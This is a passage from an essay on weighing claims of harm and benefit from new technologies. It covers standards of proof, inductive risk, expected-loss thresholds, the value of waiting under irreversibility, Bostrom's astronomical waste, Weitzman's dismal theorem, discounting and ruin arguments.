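Claims of benefit may often deserve the larger discount, since a company usually has the product, the laboratory and the data, and its critics may have none of these. But distrust of a promoter does not make harm more likely than benefit. It lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, which leaves readers closer to the odds they had before the report. To shift those odds towards harm, they need other evidence, such as evidence of what the company left out. Readers also have to discount claims from people they agree with, which may be harder when the news is alarming, since some experiments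 suggest that people believe warnings more readily than reassurances.

### How past forecasts turned out

Counting earlier promises and warnings might show which are more often right. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of the forecasts had been good and timely, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had been. These figures measure only how often the technologies arrived, so they don't show whether people were better off with them.

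*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms. It accepted only four as cases in which regulators had mistakenly acted against a suspected harm: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not yet settled. But regulators had never acted on some of the alarms. Those warnings could still have been false, so the number of false warnings may be higher than four.

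The two failure rates, half for promises and 4 or 5 per cent for warnings, can't be compared directly because Albright started with a list of forecasts and checked what happened, while Hansen and colleagues started with cases that critics had already picked out. Supporters of precaution often cite another collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), which describes harms such as asbestos disease that followed ignored warnings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this history a sort of "inductive evidence" for changing how governments regulate risk. The collection does show that regulators have ignored good warnings, but because it starts with disasters, it omits warnings that no disaster followed. It therefore can't show what share of warnings were correct, which could be ten in twenty or ten in two thousand.

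Warnings and promises can also change what happens. Jonas, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, thought it very unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things "did not turn out so bad after all". People make such prophecies to prevent the disaster. Governments phased out the gases that Molina and Rowland had warned about, which prevented most of the ozone loss that would otherwise have followed. Someone carelessly scoring past predictions could mark that warning as false, and could also miss the benefits of a technology that regulators refused, since nobody got to see them. A promise can also help to bring about its own success. Chip makers planned their research around the expectation that chips would keep improving, which may be part of the reason forecasts about computing did so well.

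A fairer study would collect promises and warnings from the time they were made, decide in advance what counts as coming true, and record how people responded. Claims without a date, such as the promise that medicine will one day stop ageing, can never be shown to be false, so the study would also need a rule for handling them. Narrow groups of cases with complete records are easier to use. For example, roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market, so the promoter of a new drug should start from that rate and then explain why this drug is different. The first machine of its kind belongs to no such group, and an average over everything that futurists and campaigners have predicted is a poor substitute for examining how the machine would work.

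## Standards of proof that depend on the cost of error

A regulator who restricts every pesticide with more than a 5 per cent chance of being harmful needs a reason for choosing 5 per cent rather than 1 or 50. The reason is usually how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared testing a drug for a lethal dose of poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. A wrong answer about the drug could kill people, so the tester should be much more confident before passing the drug than the buckles.

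Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that scientists therefore make value judgements as part of doing science. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

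### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot suit them both, so she should report the probability and let each of them decide.

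Rudner had already answered this objection. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability accepts a hypothesis about what the probability is, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even hypotheses of that kind, but he admitted that his view had great difficulties. For instance, physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

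Jeffrey's division of labour would be very useful in arguments about technology, because it separates the evidence from the decision about how cautious to be. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that value judgements enter before there is any probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the doubtful cases by majority vote.

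A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to rules that are too lax. Calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms and make companies pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the pathologists could recognise other damage in the livers of rats on the higher doses.

*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* contends that Douglas does not refute Jeffrey. The pathologists could have reported the borderline growths separately and let regulators decide how to count them. But a study involves hundreds of such choices, and no minister will read about them all. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that scientists who advise policy makers have to make some value judgements for practical reasons. They can at least treat favourable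 and unfavourable findings alike. If they count doubtful tumours as cancer and doubtful recoveries as failures out of caution, they should say so in their report.

### One threshold for harm and one for benefit

Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful. If regulators restrict it and it is safe, people lose C. If regulators permit it and it is harmful, people lose L. The expected loss is (1 − p)C from restricting the technology and pL from permitting it, so restricting is better when

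pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. Regulators should then restrict a technology even if they are 98 per cent sure it is safe.

The rule for benefits works in the same way. Let q be the probability that the technology does what its promoters promise. If a government backs it and it fails, people lose K, the cost of a false promise. If the government refuses it and it would have worked, people lose B, the value of the missed benefit. Backing it is better when

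qB > (1 − q)K, or q > K/(K + B).

If K is 1 and B is 99, this threshold is also 1 per cent. A large possible benefit therefore lowers the standard of proof as much as an equally large possible harm does. Jeffrey used the possibility of a large benefit to explain why Socrates, in Plato's *Meno*, defends inquiry without being certain that it leads to knowledge. Jeffrey gave knowledge a value of 1,000 "for amusement" and calculated that inquiry would be rational even with a 0.001 chance of success.

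Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 99, a 2 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 99, and a 96 per cent chance of making little difference. Both probabilities are above 1 per cent, so the harm rule requires regulators to stop the technology and the benefit rule requires them to back it.

The mistake was leaving the large gain out of C. A society that needlessly refuses the technology gives up a 2 per cent chance of gaining 99, which is worth about 2. If that is its main loss, C is 2 rather than 1, and the threshold for harm rises to about 2 per cent, which equals the probability of harm and makes the decision a tie. Going ahead would be better if the gain had a 3 per cent chance and the loss still had 2, and refusing would be better if those chances were reversed.

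The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guards against such conflicts by requiring that the principle not recommend against its own precautions. If losing a cure counts as a serious harm, a rule of preventing any serious harm with a probability above 1 per cent both requires and forbids a ban in this example. Steel would require stronger evidence until the conflict disappears, which here means a threshold of at least 2 per cent. The rule then applies to neither outcome, so it doesn't help regulators decide.

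In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik favours comparing expected gains and losses directly. He imagines two new pesticides, one with a 90 per cent chance of causing cancer and one with a 40 per cent chance. Someone who assumes the worst about both has no reason to spend more on controlling the first. A 1 per cent threshold has a similar defect, because both pesticides exceed it. Tomasik still favours great caution about technologies such as molecular manufacturing, because a mistake might do damage that lasts indefinitely. He bases this caution on estimates of the losses, which a promoter of the technology can challenge.

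### Guilt, illness and danger

Lawyers reached the same formula by thinking about trials. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is greater than

1/(1 + Dg/Di),

where Di is the harm done by convicting an innocent person and Dg is the harm done by acquitting a guilty one, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. This equals Di/(Di + Dg), which has the same form as C/(C + L). If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

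People often defend the high standard of proof in criminal trials by pointing to the high stakes. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and that scaling up both errors equally leaves the threshold unchanged. If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent, and it is still 1 per cent if both are a million times larger. So anyone who says that the stakes of a technology are enormous also has to say which mistake would be worse, and by how much.

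Kaplow also compares courts with hospitals. Doctors would be foolish to operate whenever a patient was more likely than not to have a disease. They need to know how much the operation helps people who have the disease, how much it hurts people who don't, and what else they could try. He thinks the comparison is fairly close for rules about future conduct, which would include decisions to approve a technology.

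The threshold applies to the probability after all the evidence is in, which is different from the strength of the evidence. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, measures strength by the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often the evidence turns up when an act is harmful than when it is not. By Bayes' rule, regulators should restrict a technology when

likelihood ratio > (odds of safety before the evidence) × C/L.

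With C at 1 and L at 99, regulators should restrict a technology that began with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful only if they see evidence at least about ten times as likely if it is harmful as if it is safe. If it began with a 1 in 10 chance, they should restrict it before seeing any evidence, and lift the restriction only for evidence at least eleven times as likely if it is safe as if it is harmful. The same costs of error can therefore put the burden of proof on the critic in one case and on the promoter in another.

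When people know the standard of proof, it also affects what they do before any case comes up. Kaplow points out that the prospect of liability deters harmful acts but also discourages some good ones. A low standard of proof for banning technologies would probably make developers more careful, but it would also stop some of them from starting useful projects.

Some lawyers distrust all such arithmetic. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, thought that people had greatly exaggerated its usefulness in court. It is hard to apply to speculative technologies because nobody knows p or q. Sometimes this does not matter. If informed estimates of the probability of harm run from 3 to 30 per cent and the threshold is 1 per cent, everyone making those estimates can agree to restrict the technology. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the formula gives no answer, and whoever bears the burden of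 proof loses.

Jeffrey allowed that extreme caution is sometimes right, but he thought that always assuming the worst to get around this problem amounted to treating nature as an opponent who knows what people fear. Always assuming the best has the same fault, because it treats nature as if it wanted to please people.

### Whose losses count

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about how severe a harm would be. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosophers Carter and Peterson think this creates a dilemma for using the precautionary principle as a decision rule. If the evidence it requires does not depend on the severity of the damage, regulators need equally good evidence to stop an experimental nuclear reactor whether a meltdown would kill ten people or ten billion, which is absurd. If it does, somebody has to decide whose view of the severity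 counts. An environmental agency may regard the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska as a terrible loss, while a construction company may not.

Carter and Peterson consider three ways to decide and reject them all:

- Damage counts as severe if anybody thinks it is. Almost all damage would then be severe, and the evidence required would be far too weak.
- Everyone's view counts equally. Developers will always play the damage down and agencies will always play it up, so the average will hardly change when the real damage does.
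- Different people's views count in different cases. Regulators would then need another rule to tell them whose view to use in each case.

Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that any rule involving costs and values requires people to weigh competing interests, which they normally do through politics. Once they have settled the costs, they can work out how much evidence to require without weighing the interests again. Carter and Peterson reply that the problem is in stating the rule, not in applying it. They argue that a rule of giving any surplus to the neediest is clear even if people disagree about who the neediest are. They don't think anyone can state the precautionary principle as clearly once the evidence it requires depends on how severe the harm would be.

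But C/(C + L) seems clear, and disputes about L are disputes about how to apply it. The objection to averaging is also weaker than it seems, because it concerns the average of what interested parties claim. The number of people who would die still rises from ten to ten billion, whatever the developer claims. Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument. Regulators would still have much to argue about under his answer, since a company that has reason to play down L also has reason to exaggerate B.

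### Doubts about very small risks

Carter and Peterson's second puzzle concerns risks that regulators ignore as too improbable. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a substance will cause cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that this figure is correct. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in 100 billion, so the substance seems safer the less anyone trusts the expert.

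Steglich-Petersen would instead calculate the probability that the substance is safe, so that doubt about that probability counts against safety. He justifies this by citing the reversed burden of proof in many versions of the precautionary principle. Carter and Peterson reply that the reversed burden needs its own justification. They add that it settles who must provide information, not how to combine probabilities.

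The puzzle has a simpler solution, because the multiplication covers only the case in which the expert is right. Suppose that if the expert is wrong, the chance of cancer is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then

(0.01 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.99 × 1/1,000),

which is about 1 in 1,000, or roughly a million times the expert's figure. Doubt raises the estimate here because a figure so close to zero has much more room to be too low than too high. It would raise an estimate of benefit that started at one in a billion, too. But if a promoter is 99 per cent sure of a benefit, doubt will mostly lower the figure. Promoters often describe the danger of a technology as negligible and its benefit as nearly certain, and in those cases an even-handed reader's doubts will count against the technology twice.

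### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If C stays at 1 while L grows, the threshold for harm falls towards zero. When L is a trillion, the threshold is about one in a trillion. The threshold for benefits falls in the same way as B grows. Someone who would ban a technology over a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin should therefore be willing to pursue a one-in-a-trillion chance of paradise, if the stakes are as large and the cost as small.

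Most people would rather do neither, but it is hard to find a principle that lets them refuse. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1 per cent less likely to work than the last. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies at once.

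Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about such choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a tiny enough chance is never a reason to refuse, because some finite reward is always large enough to make it better than a sure good.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the reward, however vast, can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity:** one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

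The same choice arises for harms. A reckless person would accept 1,000 years of certain misery to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently longer period. A timid person would sometimes risk a vastly longer period of misery because its probability is slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas find these attitudes about as implausible as the same attitudes towards rewards, but think their arguments count, if anything, more heavily against timidity about harms.

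Timidity is easiest to explain if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. If no loss can be more than 10,000 times as bad as C, the threshold for harm never falls below about 1 in 10,000. But a limit also implies that a disaster close to it becomes hardly any worse when it kills a thousand times as many people. If a limit is harder to believe in for harms than for benefits, as Beckstead and Thomas's remark suggests, that is some reason to give extreme fears more weight than extreme hopes, though a fairly weak one, since they reject limits on many benefits too.

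People could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off, as regulators do with some food additives. They would then have to ignore unlikely benefits as well as unlikely harms. Small chances of either can also add up over many projects, such as gene-splicing experiments.

### When more is worth less

The benefits of a technology might be limited because extra money helps a poor person more than a rich one. If the same is true of whole societies, a technology that makes everybody much richer may do less good than its promoters expect, while one that ruins everybody does immense harm.

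The size of this effect depends on how fast the returns diminish. Call people's present income 1. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling adds the same amount, and halving income does as much harm as doubling it does good. There is no upper limit, but making people a hundred times richer is worth less than seven doublings. Now suppose that wellbeing equals −1/income, so that it starts at −1. It can never rise above 0, however rich people become, and it falls to −2 if their income halves. Halving incomes is then at least as bad as any amount of wealth is good. On this assumption people should refuse a technology that is more likely to halve their incomes than to make them rich beyond measure. (The economist Charles Jones's model of growth from artificial intelligence depends heavily on assumptions of this kind.)

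This creates an asymmetry only when the gain goes to people who are already fairly comfortable and the possible loss is large. A higher income does far more for people who cannot afford food or medicine. And when a loss is small, such as a 1 per cent fall in a rich country's income, it does almost exactly as much harm as a gain of the same size does good.

The benefit must also be something people need less the more of it they have. Saving lives does not meet this condition, because the millionth person saved gains as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas note that on the most natural utilitarian view, improving n lives is n times as good as improving one. Deaths add up in the same way, so diminishing returns give no reason to treat a technology that might save a million lives differently from one that might end a million.

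An analyst should allow for diminishing returns only once. If B and L already measure wellbeing, the formulas need no further adjustment. If they measure money, she should first convert them to wellbeing. Suppose a gain and a loss that looked equal in money are worth 5 and 99 in wellbeing, while C and K are both 1. The threshold for harm is still 1 per cent, but the threshold for benefit is now 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

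## Irreversible harm, delayed benefit and the value of waiting

In the formulas for standards of proof, regulators either restrict a technology or permit it and live with the result, but usually they could also wait. Critics of new technologies can therefore make what is probably their best practical argument, that people can still enjoy a benefit after a delay but nobody can restore a ruined world.

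In 1935 sugar researchers in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging crops. The toads did little to the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. Australia may now have 200 million cane toads, and nobody knows how to get rid of them. A few years of trials in enclosures would probably have shown that the toads were useless against the beetles. If the trials had gone well, the growers would have lost some sugar while they waited, but they could still have released the toads afterwards.

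### Jonas's rule

Jonas's practical rule, as Franzini Tibaldeo quotes him, is to give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis". He thought that humanity's first duty is to go on existing, because without people there would be no responsibility in the world. A disaster that ends humanity also ends every chance of making up for it. The rule therefore does not depend on his claim that experiments fail more often than they succeed.

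In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas limited the rule to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, as distinct from "mere fearful fantasies". A critic still has to give some reason to expect the disaster, such as a mechanism. But if the critic's fear and the promoter's hope are equally well grounded, the rule gives priority to the fear. Jonas also thought that a leader may stake everything to avert a supreme evil but never to gain a supreme good, because people can live without the good.

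That is true of people whose lives are already tolerable, but a person with a fatal cancer cannot live without a cure. Jonas could reply that cancer will not end humanity, which is a good reason to apply his rule only to disasters that would. But he extended the rule to forbid risks to the "essence" of humanity as well as to its existence. Someone could argue that brain implants or very long lives threaten that essence, and the rule would then block them even if people could later give them up.

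### From Rio to Wingspread

According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, West German environmental policy was already using a principle of precaution in the mid-1970s. The best-known version dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments declared there that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

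The Rio version removes an excuse for doing nothing, but it does not require anyone to act. The Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. It also requires people to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

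Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the one in the Rio Declaration. He considers them truisms, but useful ones because some people reject them. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify requiring companies to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

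The Rio version remains sensible when applied to benefits. Uncertainty about whether a vaccine will work, for example, is no reason to postpone cost-effective research on it. Applying the Wingspread version to benefits would mean that any activity that promises a benefit should go ahead, and its opponents must prove that the benefit will not arrive. Few people would accept that, so supporters of the Wingspread version need to explain why harm is different. Irreversibility is the obvious explanation, but the Wingspread wording does not mention it.

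### When to choose the best worst case

Some philosophers formalize precaution as a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why this is a poor rule in general. A cautious option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bold option is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the cautious option because 6 is more than 5. But if things have a 99 per cent chance of going well, the bold option is worth 14.9 on average and the cautious one only 6.99.

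The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed using maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- People cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can estimate them only very unreliably.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
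- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks his principle suits climate change as well. On his view, disagreements about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. People who agree on the conditions still have to choose a remedy. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that climate ethics should go beyond a precautionary principle about catastrophes, because it has been better at diagnosing the problem than at solving it.

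Mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions very well. Scientists can describe an unacceptable disaster but cannot say how likely it is, and people would give up little by never making the bacteria. An experimental drug for a fatal disease fails the second condition, because the patient cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. The worst outcome is death whether or not she takes the drug, so maximin gives her no reason to refuse it.

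Gardiner's rule therefore does not apply when the benefit to people who need it is large enough. People still have to agree on whose needs count. Cheaper food, for example, may matter little to healthy people in a rich country, but it matters a great deal to hungry people elsewhere.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible decisions call for extra caution even when people can estimate the probabilities. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that people could preserve or develop. If they preserve it this year, they can still develop it next year, after learning more about what it is worth, but if they develop it this year, they cannot reverse the decision in light of what they learn. Preserving the land therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until they know more. Option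 value matters even to someone who cares only about the average outcome and does not mind risk.

Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm worth −300. Launching it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

This looks like a reason to go ahead. But suppose people could wait a few years, which would cost a tenth of the benefit but would reveal whether the technology is harmful. They would launch it only if it turned out to be safe, so waiting is worth

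0.8 × 90 = 72.

They give up 8 in delayed benefit and avoid an expected loss of 60.

If they learn nothing by waiting, a later launch still carries the full risk and is worth only 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12. A pause without research is therefore worse than no pause. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was better because it came with a request for research.

The chance to launch may also disappear during the wait. If r is the probability of losing it, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 72, which is more than 20 if r is below about 72 per cent. But small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

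| Assumption | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 20 | 72 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 20 | 12 |
| Tests give the right answer 90 per cent of the time | 20 | 59 |
| Tests give the right answer 60 per cent of the time | 20 | 19 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but the chance has a 50 per cent risk of disappearing | 20 | 36 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but people could also withdraw a harmful technology after a loss of only 30 | 74 | 72 |

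The last row shows that the best choice depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. If people can notice the harm and stop it before the loss reaches 40, it is better to launch now and learn from experience. Companies roughly follow this approach with new websites, but it would be foolish to use it with a self-spreading organism.

Waiting is therefore preferable because of learning and irreversibility, which apply to benefits as well as harms. Closing the laboratories and letting the experts retire may also be irreversible. A permanent ban is worth 0 in this example, so waiting is better than a ban too. Option value supports a pause with research and a review date, but not a ban that nobody intends to reconsider.

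Precautions can be irreversible as well. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 2000) points out that a government that makes power companies buy expensive equipment cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. That is a reason to wait before regulating, but pollution that stays in the environment for centuries is a reason to regulate early, and a full account of option value includes both.

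Sometimes the only way to learn a technology's effects is to use it. A trial on an island may show how an altered insect affects local plants, but a small trial cannot show what happens when billions of people depend on a technology. Supporters of a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn during it, and promoters should be able to say how they would notice harm and stop it after a launch.

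### Risks on both sides

Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Like Harris and Holm, he objects that caution carries risks too, so the principle forbids every option, including inaction. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal, which also does harm through its smoke and greenhouse gases. When regulators demand long trials to protect patients from bad drugs, they also deprive patients of good ones.

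Sunstein gives numbers for both sides in the case of arsenic. In 2001 American officials were considering reducing the arsenic allowed in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and about 112 lives. But regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some researchers estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million it costs. At those rates the limit would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year, which could be more or fewer than it prevents. Sunstein does not endorse these estimates, but he thinks they are plausible enough to make the principle useless here.

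He is right that nobody can be cautious about everything, but this doesn't refute the argument from waiting, which already accounts for what is lost by delaying. The argument is of little help with arsenic because both options may kill some people each year, and the government can change the limit later if it made a mistake. When neither option threatens permanent harm to society as a whole, officials have no special reason to prevent one kind of death rather than the other.

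A delayed benefit is also lost to anyone who dies waiting for it. In November 1981 American regulators approved timolol, a heart drug, for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimates at the time suggested it would save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. If those estimates were right, each month of delay led to about 600 to 800 avoidable deaths. Critics of the regulators had complained for years that Europeans already had similar drugs. But British doctors largely stopped using one of those drugs, practolol, in the mid-1970s, after it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

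Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths from an accident, so an analysis should count them among the harms of waiting. In the earlier example, waiting is still better only if the delay destroys less than 75 per cent of the benefit, because 0.8 × 25 is 20. A delay that destroys 90 per cent of the benefit, such as a long vaccine trial during an epidemic, would be a mistake at those odds.

Irreversibility creates a strong asymmetry between a harm and a delayed benefit only if the harm would continue long after the delay is over. A disaster that ends civilisation meets this condition because it would remove the benefits of every later year, while a year's delay loses one year of benefits, however painful that is.

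### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this comparison to an extreme in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If people eventually settle other star systems, an immense number could live there, and each moment of delay wastes energy that could have supported them. On his more cautious estimate, about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

That sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years and a disaster that ended humanity would lose all of that time. If the future could last T years, each about as valuable as the next, then a delay of D years loses a share D/T of it. A delay that lowers the probability of extinction by x is therefore worthwhile when

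x > D/T.

If T is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

In this argument, extinction is so much worse than delay mainly because it would prevent an enormous good, and only partly because it would kill the people alive at the time. By the same reasoning, anything else that prevented that good forever, such as a permanent worldwide ban on the necessary technology, would be nearly as bad. Promoters and critics can both use the argument, as long as they are talking about permanent losses.

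The conclusion also depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Someone who counts only people already alive has a stronger reason to hurry, as Bostrom recognised. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. If a technology would give extremely long lives to everyone alive when it arrives, a year's delay would deny this to the 0.75 per cent who die in that year, while a disaster would deny it to everyone. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This is a serious consideration in disputes over when to build advanced AI.

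To be worthwhile, a delay has to make people safer overall. If a technology would protect humanity from other dangers, those dangers continue during the delay. Suppose they have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year and the technology would remove them. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, so it must lower the technology's own risk by more than that. If researchers learn nothing in those ten years, the delay increases the total risk.

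### The dismal theorem

Probabilities are often the weak point in such calculations, since nobody has a record of civilisations ending. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this ignorance can itself be a reason for extreme caution. His "dismal theorem", which he applied to climate change, has three main steps:

1. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they are unsure how far the real warming could be from their best estimate. As they consider more extreme warming, its probability falls only slowly. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
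2. In a common economic model, wellbeing falls without limit as people's income approaches zero.
3. The losses can then grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected loss has no upper limit, and people should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid it.

A simpler example shows how a fat tail has this effect. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a loss of 2, a 1 in 4 chance of a loss of 4, a 1 in 8 chance of a loss of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chances are instead 3 in 4, 3 in 16, 3 in 64 and so on, the probability falls to a quarter each time the loss doubles, and the expected loss is only 3.

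*Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016) calls Weitzman's argument a mathematical version of Pascal's wager. The comparison is fair if the possible loss is infinite, because cutting emissions could conceivably lead to ruin too, perhaps through an economic depression and a nuclear war. If the loss is finite, however, the probabilities matter. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, so they have good reason to think high emissions make extreme warming more likely.

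The economist William Nordhaus gave several replies, including a warning in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety", because they could make the same argument about biotechnology, nanotechnology, runaway computers and many other things. Society cannot give up almost everything to avoid each of these risks.

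He also doubted that people would let the worst case happen. It would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably large damage, and governments that ignored the signs for decades. If governments respond as they learn more, the worst outcomes become much less likely. This is a good reply about a danger that develops slowly, but a poor one about an engineered epidemic that spreads around the world in weeks. Even for climate change it has a limit, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after people stop emitting it.

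Weitzman did not think the loss was literally infinite. If an analyst caps how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite, but the answer may depend heavily on the cap. The estimated probabilities also change. Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, cites Weitzman's estimates of a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 degrees of warming within two centuries if people did nothing, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20. In 2021 the UN's climate panel concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5 degrees in the long run, which makes such extremes look considerably less likely.

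A promoter could apply the theorem's reasoning to benefits, which may also have fat tails. If a technology has a 1 in 2 chance of bringing a gain of 2, a 1 in 4 chance of 4, and so on, the expected gain has no limit either. Weitzman's model avoids this result because each extra unit of income adds less to welfare than the last, so the asymmetry between harms and benefits is much weaker for benefits such as saved lives.

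### Who would be richer later

Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later, a practice called discounting. This can make a permanent harm look small. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a loss of $10,000 in two hundred years counts for about $4 today. One common justification is that economic growth will make later generations richer, so they will need the money less.

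Nordhaus used a thought experiment to show why some discounting seems necessary. Suppose that from 2200 onwards, climate change will reduce each person's consumption from $130,000 a year to $129,870. He calculated that, at the very low discount rate used in a British government review, people today should cut their consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to prevent this. That seems far too much to ask of people who are so much poorer than those who would benefit.

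Rendall agrees that we may refuse to make large sacrifices for people who will be much better off anyway. But he argues that an average can conceal scenarios in which our descendants are poor. If climate change has a 1 per cent chance of impoverishing most of them, we should not give their losses in that scenario less weight just because they would be rich in the other 99 per cent.

This supports treating some delayed benefits differently from permanent harms. If a technology would mainly benefit people who are already comfortable, a delay harms them little, while a ruined economy would hurt people who have nothing to spare. But the argument depends on how well off people would be, so it also applies to benefits. A ten-year delay in a malaria vaccine would harm some of the poorest people alive, and an analyst should not discount that loss on the grounds that the world is growing richer on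 average.

### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, argue that people should never weigh benefits against ruin, by which they mean a loss from which there is no recovery. If an action might cause severe harm worldwide, they would require its proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe, but they accept ordinary risk management for local harms, where people can survive a mistake and try again.

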